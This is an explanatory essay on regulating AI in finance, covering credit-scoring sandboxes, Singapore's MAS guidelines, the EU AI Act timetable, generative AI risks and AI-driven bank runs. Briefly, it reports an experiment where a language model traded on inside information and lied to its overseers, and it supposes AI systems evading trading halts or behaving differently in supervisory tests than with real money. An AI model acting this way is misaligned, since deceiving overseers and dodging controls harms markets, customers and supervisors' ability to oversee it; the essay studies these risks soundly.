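Someone has to pay for the experiment. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 such loans of $500 for a year at 20% interest, and a quarter of the borrowers repay nothing. It earns $75,000 in interest from the other 750 borrowers and loses $125,000 on the 250 who default, so it is $50,000 down before paying for staff or funding. A lender might accept this loss to find 750 good customers whom its rivals overlook. It would be much less willing if the regulator made it share the data with those rivals, though sharing would help excluded groups most. Public money could cover part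 of the loss, which seems fairer than charging the participants higher interest, since the data would be useful to every lender.

The borrowers bear a risk too. The 250 who default would leave the sandbox with worse credit records, and a single default is unusually damaging for someone with little credit history. To protect the people the scheme is supposed to include, a regulator could keep sandbox defaults out of ordinary credit files and cap the size of the loans.

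Open banking offers a cheaper source of data, such as records of rent and wages, for some of them, but it does not help people without a bank account. Remolina prefers it to scraping social media because a financial regulator oversees the data sharing.

Remolina's remaining proposal addresses regulatory arbitrage. Online lenders and large technology companies may use the same kinds of models as banks under lighter rules, and she worries that they can use alternative data to find people desperate enough to accept bad terms. These loans are easy to get but hard to repay, so some borrowers fall into a cycle of dependency. She wants the same rules for all lenders, including a duty to tell borrowers what information the lender passes to credit bureaus.

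The argument for treating all lenders identically is persuasive for consumer protection, since a borrower suffers the same harm whatever licence the lender holds. It is weaker for capital requirements, because banks hold capital largely to protect depositors and some lenders take no deposits. Equal rules on testing and disclosure would close the gap that matters for credit scoring without requiring every small lender to be regulated as a bank.

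### Singapore's tools

Singapore first set principles and then focused heavily on how firms could test against them. MAS's FEAT principles cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics in finance. Fairness means that a firm can justify its use of personal characteristics and checks its models for accuracy and bias. The ethics principle holds AI decisions to at least the same standard as human ones. Under the accountability principle, firms are accountable both internally and to the people their decisions affect. Transparency includes telling those people about the use of AI and explaining its consequences. Firms should do more to meet the principles for more important models.

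Fairness is hard to program, so MAS set up Veritas to translate the principles into methods. According to Finextra's *Singapore builds software toolkit to help FIs use AI responsibly*, MAS and a consortium of 27 industry players published five white papers on how to assess AI against the principles, along with open-source software that automates the fairness calculations. The software has plug-ins for a firm's own systems and covers credit scoring specifically. If the invented lender knew its applicants' gender, it could load that data with its scores and repayment records, and the software would calculate the gaps. The lender would still have to decide which gap mattered.

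AI Verify, launched in May 2022, is for companies in any industry. It combines technical tests with a checklist that companies complete about their own processes. The foundation that supports AI Verify announced Project Moonshot in May 2024 to extend testing to generative AI. Project MindForge addresses the risks of generative AI in finance. Participants in its first phase concluded in 2023 that the FEAT principles were still broadly relevant but needed additions. A lender with an ordinary scoring model would find Veritas the most useful.

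### What an audit can miss

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an AI system, and of how people use it, against stated criteria such as fairness or robustness. In 2022 Remolina considered Veritas a very good step towards assessing fairness in credit scoring, although it did not address all of her concerns. In a fuller assessment, *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions* (2025), she finds that Singapore's tools go beyond abstract ethics by providing measurable standards for particular uses. She credits this to a regulator that leads the work and collaborates with industry, but she also identifies four limits.

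The tools' most serious limit is that they are voluntary, because a lender that suspects its model would fail has the least reason to test it. Self-assessment makes this worse, because the company that wants a good result also chooses the data and the measures.

Remolina doubts that larger or more fragmented jurisdictions could easily copy Singapore's model. Singapore has one financial regulator that can bring the major banks into a consortium. In the United States, several federal agencies and fifty states share the supervision of lenders. Other jurisdictions could easily adopt the software, since it is open source, but would find it harder to agree on how to use it.

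Algorithmic audits also have no universally accepted standard. One auditor of the invented lender could compare approval rates and report bias against men, while another could compare scores with defaults and report bias against women, even if both did their work competently. A lender free to hire either could choose the one whose method gave the conclusion it wanted.

Finally, Remolina argues that audits should cover organisations and people as well as software. Suppose a model passes every test, but loan officers may overrule its refusals and do so more often for applicants who remind them of themselves. The final decisions would be discriminatory, but an audit of the model would not detect this. An auditor can catch it by testing the final decisions instead of the model's scores. That takes little extra effort if the bank records who overruled what, so this limit seems easier to fix than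 the others.

### From voluntary tools to supervisory expectations

MAS has since dealt with part of the first limit. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed AI model risk, and that December it published the good practices it found, as Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025) recounts. On 13 November 2025 MAS opened a consultation on formal guidelines. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) summarises the draft, which covered oversight, risk management systems, the capabilities a firm needs, and controls over the life cycle of an AI system, including fairness, explainability, human oversight and testing.

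MAS released a toolkit from the second phase of MindForge in March 2026, while it was considering the responses. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the toolkit contains case studies from participating firms and a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that firms can adjust their approach to the nature and scale of their AI use. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, but the final guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those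 on life cycle controls and capability apply from 7 October 2028. The second group matters most to a person applying for a loan.

The guidelines are supervisory expectations, not legislation, but a bank has strong reasons to satisfy its supervisor, so "voluntary" no longer describes the position well. They also settle the question Remolina raised in her 2025 slides of how technology vendors and financial institutions should share responsibility. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers even if another company developed or operates it, so a bank remains accountable for credit scores it buys from a vendor.

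Much of what the 2022 paper proposed has not been done. A principles-based approach leaves each firm considerable freedom over how to test for unfairness, and internal risk controls do not give borrowers a right to see what a lender has inferred about them. The guidelines also apply only to institutions that MAS regulates. The Ministry of Law regulates Singapore's licensed moneylenders, so the regulatory arbitrage that worried Remolina is still possible.

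The EU has legislated but has also delayed. Its AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them for a group of uses that includes credit assessment, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring models. If neither timetable slips again, European lenders will face binding duties about ten months before MAS expects Singapore's lenders to have their life cycle controls in place.

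## Generative AI and risks to financial stability

Algorithmic credit scoring is a form of predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from data. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, from patterns in existing material. A bank might use a predictive model to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, and a generative model to write the message explaining to the customer why it blocked her card. The bank can test the predictive model by checking its estimates against which payments turned out to be fraudulent. The message is harder to test because many different messages would be acceptable, and a false message can still be well written.

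Banks also use generative AI to help train other AI models. JPMorgan Chase uses it to create artificial transactions, then trains its fraud detection models on them without exposing real customers' data. Most early uses were more routine. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2025), reported from a workshop of 38 experts that financial firms used language models to analyse and write text, and increasingly to communicate with customers.

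### Why the task matters

In *Generative AI in finance* (2024), Remolina argues that the risks of generative AI depend on the context and sector in which people use it. She points out that generating financial advice has different implications for society from generating a picture of a turtle. She set out to map the ethical and legal risks for finance because most earlier work had concerned predictive AI. She proposes a "functional approach", which in financial regulation usually means writing rules for what a service does, regardless of who provides it or what technology they use. Under such rules, a customer who received unsuitable investment advice would have the same protection whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

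Remolina gives a fuller list of risks in *Mapping GenAI regulation in finance and bridging the gaps* (2025). She takes two of them from the 2024 paper. One is "financial hallucination", in which a model produces false information that leads to bad advice or a wrong risk assessment. The other is that staff may expose confidential data by using public AI services, especially at small institutions that cannot afford their own models. She adds bias, copyright disputes over training material, market instability, and the danger that a model will produce reckless or deceptive financial strategies.

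Most of these risks exist in other industries too, so the list supports her argument only if finance changes how much harm they do. It often does, since a false statement about a mortgage can lead to someone losing their house. Her evidence on the benefits is weaker because it comes largely from companies. She repeats a report that Mastercard cut false positives in one kind of fraud detection by up to 200%, which is impossible because a reduction can't exceed 100%.

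Remolina has applied the same concern to courts. In 2024 she and David Socol de la Osa published "Artificial Intelligence at the Bench", on the legal and ethical challenges of using generative AI in judges' decisions, which it can inform or misinform. According to Singapore Management University, the paper is among the most-read in the journal *Data & Policy*. Here too the harm depends on how the AI is used, since a judge who relied on an invented precedent could decide a case wrongly.

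### A rule written for people

The 2025 article identifies five gaps in regulation:

- Countries and agencies have written rules that do not fit together.
- General AI laws ignore the particular risks of finance.
- Too much depends on firms regulating themselves.
- Firms have no clear standard for measuring how much harm a generative model could do.
- The rules overlook people who use AI outside any regulated firm, such as fraudsters.

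Remolina cites a fraud in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief. She thinks regulators should reconsider how banks and customers share such losses, because deepfakes now deceive even careful people.

These gaps illustrate her broader claim that lawmakers designed financial rules for human-driven processes. This can matter for the ban on insider trading. If a trader buys shares after hearing privately about a takeover, investigators try to establish what the trader knew. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. Given private information, it traded illegally and then lied to its overseers. If a bank used such a model, its staff might never have seen the information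 or ordered the trade. Yet many enforcement procedures require a legally responsible person, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB).

The opposing view is that no gap exists because a firm is responsible for its software. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The argument is convincing for duties that already fall on the firm, such as supervising its trading, but less so where liability depends on what somebody knew or intended. Legislators could fix that with a fairly narrow rule that makes a firm liable for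 trades its AI makes on inside information unless the firm had reasonable controls. So Remolina is right that gaps exist, but many rules written for people still work.

### Sector rules, general laws and agents

Remolina wants finance-specific rules that are more harmonised and backed by enforcement. These aims are in some tension, because separate rules for every sector would add to the fragmentation she criticises, but they are compatible if countries agree on similar rules for finance. Her better argument is that risks differ even within finance. An AI system that detects fraud poses no immediate threat to financial stability, whereas one that trades might. A financial supervisor can treat the two differently more easily than a general law such as the EU's AI Act can.

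Financial supervisors mostly have power over financial firms. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* observes that advice rules assume a licensed adviser who owes the client a duty of care, while general-purpose AI models have no such obligations. Someone who asks a general chatbot where to invest her pension may get no protection from rules that bind only banks and advisers. General laws can cover the companies that build these models, so it makes sense to have them alongside sector rules for financial uses.

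AI agents make this more urgent because they act on behalf of a customer or firm, for instance by moving money or placing trades. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues note in *Ex Machina* (2026), a European Central Bank working paper, that such systems can operate with minimal human oversight. Remolina's description of generative AI in finance as experimental is already dated. More importantly, agents weaken one of the safeguards that Project MindForge recommended, which is having a human check the output. An employee can read a chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent that moves a customer's savings to the best account every night is useful because nobody has to approve each transfer.

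Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms will keep humans in control, because people cannot supervise decisions made at machine speed and competition rewards firms that remove human supervision. Controls on agents would have to work without constant human attention, through limits on amounts and recipients, records of every action and a way to reverse mistakes. Even if each agent were well controlled, a million agents reacting to the same bad news about a bank could withdraw their customers' deposits within minutes.

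### From trustworthy models to a stable system

Remolina had made a broader argument about such risks in *Interconnectedness and financial stability in the era of artificial intelligence* (2023), a chapter in a book she edited with Gurrea-Martínez. She argues that uses of AI may amplify some threats to financial stability, and that financial regulators lack a consistent approach to AI governance and do too little to oversee the systemic risks of some models. She concludes that trustworthy AI requires mitigating systemic risk, as well as following the usual principles of transparency, explainability, fairness, human involvement and accountability. She says this applies particularly to finance because the financial system depends on trust.

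The conclusion is reasonable, but it is unclear who should carry it out. Suppose ten funds use accurate, well-documented models, and each model recommends selling a certain bond if its price falls by 5%. Each recommendation may be sensible alone, but together the sales push the price down further and cause losses for others who hold the bond. An auditor examining the algorithm of any one model would find nothing wrong, and no fund can see what the other nine are using. Adding systemic risk to each firm's list of principles would achieve little unless a supervisor also looked at all the models together.

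The concern that similar AI models could spread trouble by leading firms to make the same decisions comes mainly from researchers other than Remolina. Danielsson and Uthemann use the term "risk monoculture" and point out that firms also buy data from the same few vendors. Remolina cites the IMF's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2023) for the related danger that excessive reliance on AI-generated reports could cause herd behaviour and mispricing. She also mentions the speed of AI decisions, but Danielsson and Uthemann explain in more detail how speed could cause a crisis.

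The risk from shared providers is closer to Remolina's own contribution. She warns that a few companies supply the large models that other AI products depend on, and that many of these companies are outside financial regulators' reach. Others had already raised a similar concern about cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power from a few large providers. ESMA's *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (2021) used a simplified model to show that outsourcing to the cloud makes the system safer only if cloud providers are significantly more resilient than the firms they serve.

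For example, suppose two banks run their own computers and each has an outage on one day in 100. If the outages are independent, both banks are down together on one day in 10,000. If they then move to a shared provider that fails on one day in 1,000, each bank has a tenth as many outages, but both are down together ten times as often.

### The doctoral project

Remolina's doctoral thesis, "Redefining Systemic Risk in the FinTech Era", consists of three papers on cloud computing, AI, and runs in decentralised finance, which offers financial services through blockchain software without a bank or broker. All three concern risks that may build up outside the institutions that financial supervisors traditionally watch.

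*Cloud Computing and Financial Stability* (2026) summarises Remolina's cloud research and compares three ways of regulating the risk from cloud services. Singapore and Australia treat these services as outsourcing and put the duties on the financial institution. The EU and the UK can also designate important providers as critical and supervise them directly. The third approach uses capital rules, which make banks hold funds against operational losses. Remolina argues that all three treat a shared risk as a larger version of one firm's risk. For instance, outsourcing rules may require every bank to have a backup plan without addressing what happens if all the banks activate their plans at once.

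She proposes mapping the whole financial system's dependence on cloud providers, requiring critical providers to hold spare capacity, and separating the controls for financial customers from the rest of the cloud. A macroprudential authority, which oversees the stability of the whole system, would coordinate this with help from cloud engineers. Spare capacity would directly address the problem of firms using their backup plans at the same time, though banks and their customers would probably pay for it. Mapping is the obvious first step because it costs less and would show how much capacity is needed. This work also specifies who should act more precisely than the 2023 chapter does.

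### What the ESRB's scientists and a model of runs add

Cecchetti and colleagues reviewed how AI might affect five sources of systemic risk: liquidity mismatches (promising cash sooner than one can raise it), common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes and leverage (investing with borrowed money). They ranked eleven features of AI by importance, starting with difficulty in monitoring AI, followed by concentration among providers, similar models, excessive trust and speed. The ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it supports both of Remolina's premises. They also observe that AI policies concentrate on protecting individuals and sheltering firms from legal liability, and may not go far enough on systemic risk.

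Its remedies rely more on existing financial regulation than on principles for trustworthy AI. They include changing capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and giving supervisors better staff and technology. Danielsson and Uthemann are more doubtful about circuit breakers, because AI systems might anticipate a halt and find ways around it.

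In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, investors must decide whether to run or stay after a shock. Let θ be the share of investors whose departure would cause a crisis, so a higher θ means a stronger system. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. A share μ of the investors are AI systems, which always get out in time if they try. Humans who try succeed only with probability *p*. A crisis occurs if θ is below

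θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Suppose *c* is half of *b* and *p* is 0.6. With no AI investors, θ* is 0.3. If half the investors are AI, it rises to 0.4. A system that fails when 35% of investors leave would then become vulnerable, even though its finances have not changed.

The result depends on assuming that AI investors withdraw more reliably than humans. In the model, slow humans protect the system because some of their money stays in when they try to leave. Any technology that helped people withdraw faster, such as a banking app, would have the same effect as AI. The model shows how speed could make runs more likely, but does not measure how much AI has done so.

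The other mechanisms have mixed effects. Better private information leaves θ* unchanged and prevents some needless withdrawals from a sound system, but makes runs on a weak one more complete. Common information can make two outcomes possible, one where everyone stays and one where everyone runs. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday volatility but make crises faster and more severe. These mixed effects fit Remolina's cautious premise that AI "may amplify some threats" better than a general claim that AI makes finance less stable.

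### When AI investors play the game

Anand and colleagues tested the behaviour of actual AI systems in a simulated mutual fund. Thirty of its 50 investors could either redeem a share for 1 or stay and hope for more. The return from staying depended on the strength of the investment, θ, and on how many others left, because the fund lost money when it sold assets early. (Here θ measures the investment's quality, not the number of departures needed for a crisis.)

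At θ = 0.7, for example, an investor who stays receives 1.4 if nobody redeems. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, she receives only about 0.92 and would have done better to redeem too. She should therefore do what she expects the others to do. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

Some simulated investors used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, over 500,000 rounds of the game. The others were separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which received a written description of the game and reasoned about what to do. Both types behaved as theory predicts when the investment was very weak or very strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched at the same point from redeeming to staying, while the language models made different predictions about what the others would do,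 and only some redeemed.

The researchers then made θ the probability of receiving the return, with a payoff of zero otherwise. The average payoff stayed the same, so an investor who cared only about averages should have made the same decision as before, and the language models mostly did. The Q-learning investors redeemed far too often because they learned to avoid staying after a few bad losses, then experimented too little to learn otherwise.

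This complicates the argument about similar models. The language models did not move together, even though they were identical, had the same instructions and used a setting meant to reduce randomness, while the Q-learning investors moved together despite learning separately. A supervisor who only counted how many firms used the same model could miss the greater danger.

But the language-model agents behaved more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of its true value. They then switched between redeeming and staying invested close to the point that theory predicts. Real investors rarely know the true value of an investment, so the disagreement in the first test may not offer much protection. The experiment also used only one language model, gave it the payoff formula, and asked it for a single decision. Newer agents that trade continuously and learn from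 one another could behave differently. The study still shows that the effect of AI on stability depends on the kind of AI and the information it has, so it is important for supervisors to know both.

### AI for supervisors

Remolina also argues in her 2023 chapter that AI can reduce systemic risk when financial supervisors use it themselves. She calls this supervisory technology, or SupTech, an example of "AI for good". Her 2025 slides list uses such as watching markets for fraud, finding networks that may be laundering money, and predicting which firms will sell customers unsuitable products. These uses are valuable, but they mostly catch misconduct. To prevent the ten funds from selling at the same time, a supervisor would need to know how their models respond to falling prices.

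Danielsson and Uthemann propose that firms register the AI systems they use for critical functions, so that the supervisor's AI can query those systems about how they would react to a shock or a new rule. It would combine the responses, send the result back and query the systems again. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but AI could do it faster and with more rounds. However, a firm's system might respond one way in a test and behave differently when money is at stake, so supervisors would need to compare its responses with its real trades.

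Danielsson and Uthemann think AI can help supervisors identify stress but will be poor at predicting crises, because each crisis develops differently and past data cannot show how politicians and regulators will respond. They expect authorities to obtain the technology through partnerships with private companies, since building their own would require large public investment. If those companies also supply the banks, an outage could disable a supervisor's systems when they are most needed, so the supervisor should keep at least one tool that runs on a different provider.
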